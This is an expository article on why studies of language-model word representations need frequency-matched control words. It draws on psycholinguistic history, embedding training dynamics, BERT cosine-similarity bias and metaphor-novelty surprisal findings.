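# Frequency-Matched Control Words in Studies of Language Model Representations

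## Why studies of word representations need frequency-matched controls

A frequency-matched control set contains words that are about as common as the words a researcher is studying but lack the meaning in question. Researchers use these sets to check claims that a language model's internal representations encode emotion, metaphor or some other aspect of meaning. Words that share a meaning are often similarly common, so a measurement that seems to detect the meaning may be detecting word frequency instead.

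### Tokens, representations, probes and RSA

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For example, "joy" might be one token and "joylessness" three ("joy", "less", "ness"). In many models the list holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025).

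A representation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a model uses for a word or token. Every token has one in the model's vocabulary table, and each layer then computes a new vector that also depends on the surrounding text. In a toy model with three numbers per token, "joy" might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and "gravel" (0.1, 0.7, 0.4). Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per token.

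A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property off these vectors. The researcher might train it on the vectors of 300 nouns, each labeled "emotion" or "other", and then test it on 100 new nouns. If it labels most of them correctly, the vectors contain something that correlates with the label, but the researcher can't tell from this test what it is.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances between words and needs no classifier. The researcher measures the distance between each pair of words in the model, assigns each pair the distance a hypothesis predicts, and correlates the two sets. Papadimitriou and Prince, for example, test for parts of speech by giving two words a distance of 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 otherwise. In a test for emotion, "joy" and "grief" would get 0, and pairing either word with "gravel" would get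 1. The correlation is high if the model also places "joy" and "grief" closer to each other than to "gravel".

Both methods can go wrong in the same way, as an invented example shows. A researcher collects 200 emotion nouns ("joy", "grief", "envy") and 200 nouns drawn at random from a dictionary. The emotion nouns are on average ten times more common than the random ones. A probe separates the two groups with 90% accuracy on words outside its training data, where guessing would give 50%. This result doesn't establish that the model encodes emotion, because the probe may be separating the words by frequency.

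In this example, the emotion nouns are the target set, the words whose meaning is under study. The random nouns are the control set. They should match the targets in everything except that meaning, but they also differ in frequency. Frequency is therefore a confound, a property that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result.

### Measuring how common a word is

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. A few words, such as "the" and "of", make up much of any text, and a very large number hardly ever occur. In *SUBTLEX-UK*, van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) counted about 201 million words in the subtitles of three years of BBC television. Removing every string that appeared in only one broadcast left 159,235 distinct words. About 80% of the distinct words in the database occur less than once per million words.

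With a distribution like this, raw counts mislead. Two words that occur 1 and 10 times per million differ by nine occurrences per million, as do two words that occur 991 and 1,000 times per million, but the first two differ tenfold in frequency while the second two are practically equal. Averages can mislead too. A list with nine words at 1 per million and one word at 1,000 per million has a mean of about 101 per million, the same as a list of ten words that each occur about 101 times per million. A researcher who compared only the means would call these lists matched.

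Logarithms deal with both problems because equal steps on a log scale represent equal ratios. A word's log-probability is the logarithm of its share of all the words in a corpus (a body of text). This differs from its log-probability in context, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives the word after a particular stretch of text. A word that occurs 10 times per million has a share of 0.00001 and a base-10 log-probability of −5. Many programs use natural logarithms, which give about −11.5 for the same word.

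Van Heuven and colleagues proposed the Zipf scale partly because negative numbers are awkward to read. They named it after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who studied regularities in word frequency. A word's Zipf value is the base-10 logarithm of its frequency per million words, plus 3, or equivalently its base-10 log-probability plus 9. The example words below come from the team's British subtitles.

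| Zipf value | Occurrences per million words | Base-10 log-probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −8 | antifungal, proofread |
| 2 | 0.1 | −7 | doorkeeper, sunshade |
| 3 | 1 | −6 | dumpling, cornerstone |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | muffin, dirt |
| 5 | 100 | −4 | bedroom, drive |
| 6 | 1,000 | −3 | day, work |
| 7 | 10,000 | −2 | and, the |

On this scale, the two lists with equal raw means have different averages, 3.3 for the lopsided list and 5.0 for the even one. "Ten times more common on average" is likewise easiest to read as a difference of one Zipf point between the group means. In the illustration, we can assume that the emotion nouns average 4 and the random nouns 3.

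Words that never occur in the corpus need special treatment, because zero has no logarithm. Van Heuven and colleagues add one to every count and enlarge the corpus slightly to compensate:

Zipf = log₁₀[(count + 1) / (corpus size in millions + number of distinct words in millions)] + 3

This formula gives an unseen word a value of 0.70 in the full corpus but 2.23 in the subtitles of the BBC's channel for preschool children, which contain under six million words. The value of a very rare word therefore depends a good deal on the size of the corpus.

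### Two explanations of the same 90%

According to the frequency explanation, the probe in the illustration separates common words from rare ones, which have different vectors, and detects nothing about emotion. Whether frequency alone could produce 90% accuracy depends on how much the two groups overlap in frequency. Suppose the Zipf values in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. A rule that calls every noun above 3.5 an emotion word would then be right about 89% of the time, without using any information about meaning. With a standard deviation of 0.8, the groups overlap more and the same rule would be right only about 73% of the time. A tenfold difference in average frequency can therefore account for nearly all of a probe's success or only part of it.

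The meaning explanation is that the probe relies on something that the vectors of emotion nouns share and those of other nouns lack. Under this explanation, the difference in frequency is real but doesn't affect the result.

The original 90% accuracy is consistent with either explanation. To separate them, the researcher replaces the random nouns with nouns as common as the emotion words, such as "muffin" and "dirt", matching both the average frequency of 4 and the spread. The researcher then trains a new probe and tests it on words that were not in its training set. If the original probe relied only on frequency, accuracy falls to about 50%, because frequency no longer distinguishes the two groups, whereas if it relied only on meaning, accuracy stays near 90%. Accuracy of 70% would suggest that frequency accounted for some of the original success and that something else in the vectors also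 distinguishes the emotion nouns.

A probe that distinguishes emotion words from frequency-matched controls may not be detecting emotion. If the emotion words include "envy" and the controls include "muffin" and "dirt", the probe could succeed by separating abstract nouns from concrete ones. Matching on frequency rules out frequency as an explanation, but not other differences between the two sets of words.

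The result also depends on whether the researcher reuses the old probe or trains a new one. An old probe that relied only on frequency would still label about 90% of the emotion nouns correctly, but it would also label about 90% of the new, equally common nouns as emotion words, so its overall accuracy would drop to 50%. A poor score from an old probe does not prove that the vectors lack information about emotion, because the probe may have relied on frequency, an easy cue during its training, even though a better one was available. A new probe trained on matched words can't use frequency, so it can only succeed by using other information in the vectors.

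RSA needs the same replacement. In the original lists, two emotion nouns are similar in both frequency and meaning, while an emotion noun and a random noun usually differ in both. A model that arranged words only by frequency would therefore partly match the emotion hypothesis.

The numbers in the illustration are invented, but gaps of this size are real. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965) reports many of them, using a count of printed English made in the 1940s. In that count, "happiness" occurs 761 times and "unhappiness" 49 times, a difference of about 1.2 Zipf points. Zajonc also asked 100 students to choose the more favourable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more frequent one. Across 555 adjectives that describe people, the correlation between the trait's likeability and the logarithm of the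 word's frequency was 0.83. A probe for pleasant against unpleasant words would have the same problem as the invented probe for emotion.

### Where the practice comes from

Psychologists ran into this problem with human readers decades before there were language models. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and *The Word Frequency Effect in Word Processing*, a review of the research, traces this finding back more than 80 years. So when an experiment finds that people recognize one kind of word faster than another, the reason may simply be that those words are more common.

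The objection became prominent in a dispute over taboo words. Around 1950 psychologists often measured word recognition with a tachistoscope, which shows a word very briefly. *An Investigation of the Process of Word Recognition* (Lambert, 1961) describes a typical procedure, in which the experimenter shows the word for 20 milliseconds, then 30, then 40, until the person names it correctly. In 1949 Elliott McGinnies reported that people needed longer exposures for taboo words than for neutral ones, and took this as evidence of "perceptual defense", a process that keeps threatening material out of awareness. Zajonc recounts that Davis Howes and Richard Solomon replied in 1950 that the taboo words were unusually rare. A year later they showed that the exposure a word needs depends on its frequency, and Daniel Wheeler traces the main line of later research on word recognition to that finding.

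Experimenters then began to control for frequency. An earlier study had found that people recognize words from an area of life they value, such as religion, at shorter exposures than words from areas they care less about. Lambert reports that in two 1951 follow-ups that took account of frequency, the overall effect of values was no longer statistically significant, though it persisted for rare words. Solomon and Howes proposed that it persisted because religious people read more about religion, so a word like "devotion" is more common in their own reading than in a general count.

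In 1953 Leo Postman, Wanda Bronson and George Gropper compared taboo and neutral words that were equally frequent in the standard count of printed English, and people recognized the taboo words sooner. The psychologists suspected that the count underestimated how familiar taboo words were, which is plausible, since people say such words more often than publishers print them. If so, the lists were matched for frequency in print but not for familiarity, and the mismatch now favoured the taboo words. Studies of language models have the same problem whenever researchers count word frequencies in text that differs from the model's training text.

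But frequency did not explain everything. Lambert also describes a 1955 experiment in which the psychologist Newton controlled for frequency and still found more recognition errors for unpleasant words than for pleasant ones. Researchers disagreed for decades about how much emotion contributes. Larsen, Mercer and colleagues argue in *Not All Negative Words Slow Down Lexical Decision and Naming Speed* that if negative words do slow people down, most studies exaggerate the effect, because negative words tend to have other features that make them slow to recognize. Van Heuven and colleagues give emotional and neutral words as their example of lists that researchers must match on frequency.

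### Matching, adjusting and varying

Researchers can control for word frequency before a study by choosing groups of words that do not differ in it. *Interhemispheric interactions in visual word recognition* does this by comparing 150 words that have many meanings with 150 that have few, with the two groups alike in frequency, length and concreteness. Researchers can also keep unequal groups and adjust for frequency statistically, usually with a regression that includes it as a predictor. Zajonc did something similar for word length: because short words tend to be common, he recomputed the correlation between likeability and frequency with the number of letters held constant. A third option is to vary frequency on purpose and study its effects. *Steady-state EEG captures how elementary classroom instruction drives plasticity*, a study of schoolchildren, uses five-letter words with frequencies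 below 1 per million, about 221 per million and about 1,006 per million. Experimenters can also control how often people meet an item. In work that Zajonc reviews, repeated use of a nonsense word tended to make people rate it as better, and since the word had no earlier history, repetition is the likely cause.

Adjustment uses all the words, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the relationship with frequency. Van Heuven and colleagues plotted how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. Nearly half of the effect of frequency fell below 1 occurrence per million, with very little difference above 10 per million. The curve flattens even on a log scale, so a straight line through it would adjust some words too much and others too little. Matching avoids the assumption but discards words that have no suitable partner.

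A less obvious weakness of matching is that the result can depend on which matched words are chosen. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with 1,081 spoken words that listeners had tried to identify against background chatter. The researchers looked for lists of 50 words that differed in some property, such as the number of similar-sounding words, but agreed closely in the properties they wanted to control, such as frequency. Because they already knew how well listeners had done on every word, they could pick one pair of well-matched lists in which the property seemed to help recognition and another pair in which it seemed to hurt. When they chose matched lists at random instead, the comparison often missed effects present in the full set of words. Regression on a subset of the words detected those effects more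 reliably.

Liben-Nowell and colleagues were examining studies that split a continuous property into "high" and "low", which discards information. That part of their criticism does not apply to the emotion example, because emotion nouns and other nouns are already separate categories. But researchers have the same freedom to choose their words. A dictionary contains far more than 200 nouns near Zipf 4, and a researcher who tried several control sets and kept the one with the most striking result could make the probe look better or worse than it is. The simplest protection is to fix the rule for choosing controls before training the probe, which pairing programs have made easier, and to repeat the test with several control sets that satisfy the rule.

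## How frequency enters word vectors and distorts BERT similarity scores

Common and rare words get different vectors because a language model learns by predicting the next token, and some tokens occur far more often than others.

### One training step

After the model processes some text, its last layer produces a vector *h*, called the hidden state, which the model uses to predict what comes next. The model also has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Some models store these separately from the input vectors, and others use the same vectors for both. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its output vector and the hidden state. To compute it, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. If the hidden state is (1, 0, 0.5) and "joy" has the output vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the score for "joy" is 0.9 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.1. The score for "gravel",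 with the output vector (0.1, 0.7, 0.4), is 0.3.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For token *i* with output vector eᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(eᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, write the gradient of this loss for each output vector as

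∂L/∂eᵢ = −(δᵢ − pᵢ) h

where δᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Training moves each vector a small step against its gradient. With step size η, the correct token's vector changes by +η(1 − pᵢ)h, toward the hidden state, and every other token's vector changes by −ηpᵢh, away from it.

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens, "the", "joy" and "gravel", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If "joy" comes next, its vector moves toward the hidden state by 0.755ηh. The vectors for "the" and "gravel" move away by 0.665ηh and 0.090ηh, which add up to the same 0.755ηh.

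### What happens over many steps

A token with a Zipf value of 3 is the correct next token in about one of every million predictions. That prediction pulls the token's output vector toward the hidden state used to make it, while each of the others pushes the vector away from its own hidden state. Each push is tiny because the model gives the token a low probability, but the pushes come from every kind of context. A token with a Zipf value of 7 is pulled in about one of every hundred predictions. He, Shen and colleagues note in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) that these pulls and pushes make the output vectors of many tokens drift along shared directions.

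In an earlier experiment, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested which part of the gradient causes the drift. They trained a six-layer model on Wikipedia articles and classed 20% of the vocabulary as rare. The rare tokens' vectors moved away from the rest early in training, and the other vectors followed. On a scale where 1 means the vectors spread equally in all directions, the model scored 0.29 after normal training and 0.74 when the team froze the rare tokens' vectors at their random starting values.

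Yu and colleagues then split the gradient for a rare token into three parts. The first pulls the token toward contexts where it comes next, the second pushes it away from contexts where another rare token comes next, and the third pushes it away from contexts where a more common token comes next. Switching off only the third part fixed most of the problem. Leaving it on made the model's perplexity on rare tokens (a measure of prediction error) almost ten times higher.

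Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that because the pull and the pushes cancel at every step, plain gradient descent would move individual output vectors but not their average. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. For output vectors, that running average turns out to be roughly proportional to the token's frequency. The vector of a token that is 100 times rarer therefore moves about ten times as far for the same gradient, so the pushes on rare tokens outweigh the pull and the average output vector shifts.

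Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by modifying Adam to give all tokens the same divisor. In a model with 125 million parameters, the length of the average vector fell from 67% of a typical vector's length to 1%. The correlation between vector similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.15 to 0.55. But a token's frequency still correlated with the length of its vector, at +0.87, compared with −0.54 under ordinary Adam. Removing the shared drift can therefore leave a frequency confound, or even strengthen it.

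Input vectors also depend on frequency, because a token's input vector gets no gradient unless the token is in the current batch of training text. Papadimitriou and Prince point this out, and they find that rarer words keep some trace of their random starting positions. A token with a Zipf value of 5 appears about 100 times in a batch of a million tokens, while one with a Zipf value of 1 appears in about one such batch in a hundred. When a model uses the same table for input and output, both effects act on the same vector.

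### Why log frequency can become a direction

The softmax formula also suggests why frequency might appear as a straight line through the vectors, and why its logarithm matters. Imagine that the context is useless, so that the hidden state is always the same vector *c*. The best prediction for each token is then simply its share of the training text, fᵢ. Softmax produces those probabilities when

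eᵢ · c = log fᵢ + constant

for every token. The output vectors would then line up along *c* in order of log-probability. Real hidden states vary with context, but they can include a constant part that plays the role of *c*.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that a bias in GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models from 2019, encodes word frequency. The bias is a fixed vector that the model adds to every hidden state just before computing the scores for the next token. In the smallest model, the dot product of this bias with a token's output vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. Removing the bias made rare words more probable and common words less probable. The gap between the model's average prediction and the actual word frequencies, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, rose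 from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest GPT-2 it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, which suggests that larger models represent most of their frequency information elsewhere.

The constant part need not be a separate bias. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained a small recurrent model and passed its average hidden state through the output table. The top predictions were commas and words such as "and", "the" and "in". Giving a similar model a separate bias to favor such tokens shrank the average state by only 6%.

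### A frequency direction in 20 models

Sean Osier's blog post *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency / Rarity* reports the widest search for such a direction, covering 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, including chat and code models. In each model, Osier found a direction in the vocabulary table that tracks the logarithm of token frequency, typically with a correlation of about 0.9. Models with separate input and output tables had the direction in both, and in some of them the correlation was higher in the input table.

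To fit the direction, Osier first counted how often each token occurs in OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages. Osier then rotated the vocabulary table onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated axes, without discarding any. Next, Osier regressed log frequency on each component separately and kept the components that passed a significance test corrected for the number of tests. A final regression used all of the kept components together, and its weights define the direction.

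Osier held out no tokens, so the correlation of 0.9 describes the same tokens used to fit the direction. Overfitting cannot explain a correlation this high, however. With 50,000 tokens and 5,000 numbers per token, a regression on pure noise would reach a correlation of about 0.3, and the standard correction for that many predictors lowers 0.90 only to 0.89.

The choice of corpus probably had a larger effect. Osier used OpenWebText because the developers of most well-known models don't publish their training data. The correlation was weakest for CodeGemma, a set of Google models for programming, and somewhat weak for Google's general Gemma models. Osier attributes this to CodeGemma training largely on code and Gemma partly on languages other than English, while OpenWebText contains only English pages. If so, these models represent frequency in their own training data as well as the others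 do, and the correlation is low because the OpenWebText counts don't match that data.

To check this, Osier trained two small models on Shakespeare, where the true counts are available, and got the highest correlation. But these models work with single characters, so their vocabularies contain only a few dozen tokens, and a regression can easily fit so few points. The drop for the code models is better evidence that the corpus matters.

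Osier also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state to change the output. Osier tested only the smallest GPT-2, with a prompt that the model would normally continue with "Paris". Pushing toward rarity eventually produced "Cologne", and pushing toward frequency produced "London" and then "New". At the extremes, the model always gave the rarest or the most frequent token. These changes took much larger multiples than steering usually does, and Osier concluded that the model makes little use of the direction.

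One reader of the post suggested that the models might not learn the direction at all, because tokens that hardly ever occur in training stay near their starting points. Osier agreed that this happens to tokens that never or almost never appear in the training data. The direction is still a problem for a study of meaning, because a probe can exploit any direction that correlates with frequency, whether or not the model uses it and however it arose.

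### Outlier dimensions and frequent tokens

Some models rely on a mechanism that favors frequent tokens when they predict. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied outlier dimensions, which are positions in the last-layer vector that hold extreme values for most inputs. They had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words. A position counted as an outlier dimension if its median size across the passages was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among several thousand positions. The team then set these dimensions to zero and repeated the predictions.

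| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Distinct tokens predicted before | Distinct tokens predicted after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
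| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions made predictions less accurate but more varied, while zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed almost nothing. Pythia-12B also predicted common tokens less often, and the rank correlation between a token's frequency and how often the model predicted it fell from 0.70 to 0.53. When the team kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the other 5,084, Pythia predicted 195 different tokens, and 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions were "the".

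The outlier dimensions work much like the constant vector *c*. In Pythia they add about 5 to the score of "the", which multiplies its odds against a token without that bonus by about 150. They do this even in contexts where the model predicts "States". In those contexts, the other dimensions add more to the score of "States" than the outliers add to the score of "the".

The last three models in the table don't fit this account. Removing the outliers barely affected the accuracy of OPT and Gemma, and it left StableLM with fewer distinct predictions. Macocco and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions are a common way to favor frequent tokens, but not a necessary one. These dimensions can also affect studies of meaning, since a few very large numbers can dominate any similarity computed from last-layer vectors.

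### Cosine similarity in BERT

The best-known demonstration that frequency distorts similarity scores concerns BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, and it gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

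In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used Word-in-Context, a dataset of 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word. Each pair is labeled for whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water." For each pair, they computed the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the shared word. They estimated the word's frequency from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which approximate BERT's training data.

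They then regressed cosine on log frequency separately for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so that differences in the labels could not produce the result. In both groups, more frequent words had lower cosines. Frequency explained 13% of the variance for same-meaning pairs and 14% for different-meaning pairs (correlations of about −0.36 and −0.37). The effect remained when they also controlled for a word's number of dictionary senses, its part of speech, and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

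A yes-or-no version of the test shows the size of the error more clearly. The team counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs. For the most frequent tenth of the words, 54% of pairs had the same meaning according to the human labels, but only 25% did according to the cosine rule.

In a second dataset, crowd workers rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10. Cosine again fell as frequency rose, with an R² of 0.12 when the two words were the same and 0.06 when they were different. The effect persisted after the team accounted for the human ratings. But adding frequency to a regression that predicts the ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so a simple linear correction does not fix the measure.

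Zhou and colleagues propose as an explanation that the vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. They took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and computed the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. They also gave a geometric argument in two dimensions, where the sphere is a circle. Seen from the origin, a circle with radius *r* whose center is at distance *d* covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r/d). With *d* = 1, a radius of 0.2 covers 23 degrees and a radius of 0.5 covers 60. Suppose another word's vector lies along one edge of the circle, and people judge anything within 20 degrees of it to be similar. Those 20 degrees cover 87% of the smaller circle's angle but 33% of the larger one's.

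Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not explain why a frequent word has low similarity to itself in other sentences. In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) add that the argument does not extend to BERT's 768 dimensions. They repeated the test on a slightly different version of BERT and again found negative correlations, −0.30 for same-meaning pairs and −0.21 for different-meaning pairs. They attribute these to vector length, because a frequent word's average vector is longer and cosine divides by length. This is not a full explanation, since lengthening a vector raises its dot products in proportion and leaves the cosine unchanged. Their correction, which discounts the lengths according to frequency, still roughly halved the slope.

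A better explanation follows from measurements in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*. For all occurrences of a token, let *Q* be the average squared length of its vectors, *M* the squared length of their average, and *V* their spread around that average. These always satisfy Q = M + V. In BERT's middle layer, *Q* is nearly the same for common and rare tokens, while *V* rises with frequency and *M* falls. (This conflicts with the longer average vectors that Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues report for the final layer.)

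The average dot product of the vectors for two independently chosen occurrences of a word equals *M*. If all the vectors have similar lengths, the average cosine is therefore close to *M*/*Q*, in any number of dimensions. This ratio is 404.5/485.6, or 0.83, for "winked" and 239.9/494.1, or 0.49, for "once". Two random occurrences of "once" therefore have a much lower cosine similarity, on average, than two of "winked".

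Part of that difference may be real, because common words tend to have more meanings. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in sphere size, number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Their separate regressions for same-meaning and different-meaning pairs are therefore important, because they show a frequency effect even where people see no difference in meaning.

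### Comparing a common category with a rare one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the meaning of emotion nouns depends more on context than that of other nouns, and compares the 200 emotion nouns from the earlier example with the 200 random nouns. The emotion nouns have an average Zipf value of 4, and the random nouns have an average of 3. For each noun, the researcher takes two sentences that use it in the same sense and computes the cosine between BERT's two vectors for it.

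Suppose emotion makes no difference and frequency has the effect that Zhou and colleagues found for same-meaning pairs. If the standard deviation of Zipf values is 0.8, both within each group and in the Word-in-Context data, the groups differ by 1.25 standard deviations in frequency. Multiplying this difference by the correlation of −0.36 gives the emotion nouns an average cosine 0.45 standard deviations lower. With 200 nouns per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 standard deviations. The result would be highly significant, and the researcher would conclude that emotion words change more with context, although the whole difference came from frequency.

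The same bias can hide a real effect. If BERT's cosines are too low for pairs of common words, the emotion nouns will look less similar to each other than they should, and an RSA test for emotion will understate how well the model groups them. Choosing random nouns that are as common as the emotion nouns removes both errors.

*The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) reports that similarity estimates get worse when one word in a pair is much more common than the other, a problem that matching also prevents. The paper finds that frequency largely determines whether a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, and that splitting usually makes the word's representation worse. Frequency-matched lists are therefore likely to be more alike in splitting too, though a researcher should check this directly.

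### Evidence from newer models

Most of this work on cosine similarity used BERT alone. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also measured GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. In RoBERTa's middle layers, *V* falls by almost exactly the amount that *M* rises, while in GPT-2 it falls by only about a fifth as much. They attribute the difference to where each model rescales its vectors. The size of the effect in BERT is therefore not a reliable guide to its size in other kinds of model, even where the direction is the same.

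Frequency effects also appear in other measurements of more recent models. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each token's vocabulary vector moves after early training. Frequent tokens moved less in Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of models that predict the next token, where the correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model that fills in hidden words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and slightly positive for the larger one. The researchers suggest that EuroBERT's training method and more even mix of languages weaken the effect.

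Frequency also affects comparisons between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the representations of different language models align more closely for frequent words than for rare ones, and that this trend is typically stronger for the larger models in a family. If two models aligned more closely for emotion words than for technical terms, researchers would therefore need to match the two lists for frequency before attributing the difference to emotion.

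Some measurements depend only weakly on frequency. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) counts how often each vocabulary vector is among the nearest neighbors of other vocabulary vectors. In Pythia and Llama, the rank correlation between this count and frequency stayed between −0.3 and 0.3. For Pythia and one measure of similarity, it was −0.07, 0.04 or 0.29, depending on which of three corpora the frequencies came from. A researcher who uses only one corpus to check for a frequency effect could therefore miss one, or find one that another corpus would not confirm.

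## Metaphor novelty and the choice of log-probability to match

Matching two sets of words by log-probability can mean that they are equally common in a corpus, or that a model gives them equal probabilities in the sentences where they appear. Researchers usually report the in-context log-probability with its sign reversed and call it surprisal, so a word that the model expects has low surprisal.

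*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two words with similar probabilities in context but very different overall frequencies. In "The soup was seasoned with salt", the multilingual model mGPT assigns "with" a surprisal of 2.89 bits and "salt" 2.96 bits. Each bit halves the probability, so both words had about a one in eight chance of coming next. But according to wordfreq, a Python library of word frequencies, "with" makes up about one in every 140 words of English and "salt" about one in 25,000, so "with" is nearly 180 times more common.

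### Novel metaphors are mostly rare words

*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) tested which of the two quantities better predicts how novel people find a metaphor. The test used 15,155 metaphorical words in sentences from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Their novelty scores, which run from −1 (most conventional) to +1 (most novel), are based on crowd workers' ratings from an earlier project. "Closest", in a phrase about clothing "closest to pre-Hispanic forms", scored −0.19, and "prying" in "prying eyes" scored 0.59. Only 353 words reached 0.5, the threshold for counting as novel.

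The surprisal values came from the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. For the smallest model, Momen and Zarrieß also used 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They estimated each word's frequency both from wordfreq and by counting its occurrences in the training text up to each checkpoint.

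Rarer words got higher novelty scores, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for wordfreq and 0.63 for the training-text counts. Surprisal correlated less strongly with novelty, at 0.45 for the smallest finished model and 0.31 for the largest. In a random pair of one novel and one conventional metaphor, the novel one has the rarer word about 90% of the time. It has the higher surprisal 83% of the time in the smallest model and 75% in the largest.

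The smallest model does best, which is odd because it is the worst at predicting text. Studies of reading times have found the same pattern, and some researchers have concluded that small or briefly trained models make more human-like predictions. Momen and Zarrieß instead suggest that the pattern arises because the surprisal of such models is closer to word frequency.

| Model | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and frequency (wordfreq) | Surprisal and frequency (training text) | Surprisal and novelty, frequency held constant |
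|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, step 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 70M, step 64 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 70M, step 128 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 70M, step 512 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 70M, finished | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 410M, finished | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 12B, finished | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Surprisal predicts novelty best after 128 training steps, when the model has seen less than 0.1% of its training text. At that point surprisal closely tracks frequency, with a correlation of 0.95.

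The last column applies the standard formula for a partial correlation to the published values, using the wordfreq estimates. For surprisal *s*, novelty *n* and frequency *f* (scored so that rarer words get higher values), the formula is

r(s, n given f) = [r(s, n) − r(f, n) · r(s, f)] / √[(1 − r(f, n)²)(1 − r(s, f)²)]

Holding frequency constant lowers the correlation at step 128 from 0.62 to 0.09, below the finished model's 0.12. Frequency still correlates with novelty at 0.55 when the finished small model's surprisal is held constant. Nearly all of the apparent advantage of early training therefore comes from frequency.

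Momen and Zarrieß followed only the smallest model through training, but other models' predictions also track word frequency at first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints across three model architectures in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Early in training, when the models could hardly use context, a word's in-context log-probability tracked its overall frequency. It then moved toward the word's probability given the preceding word, and later given longer sequences. Larger models moved further from frequency than smaller ones.

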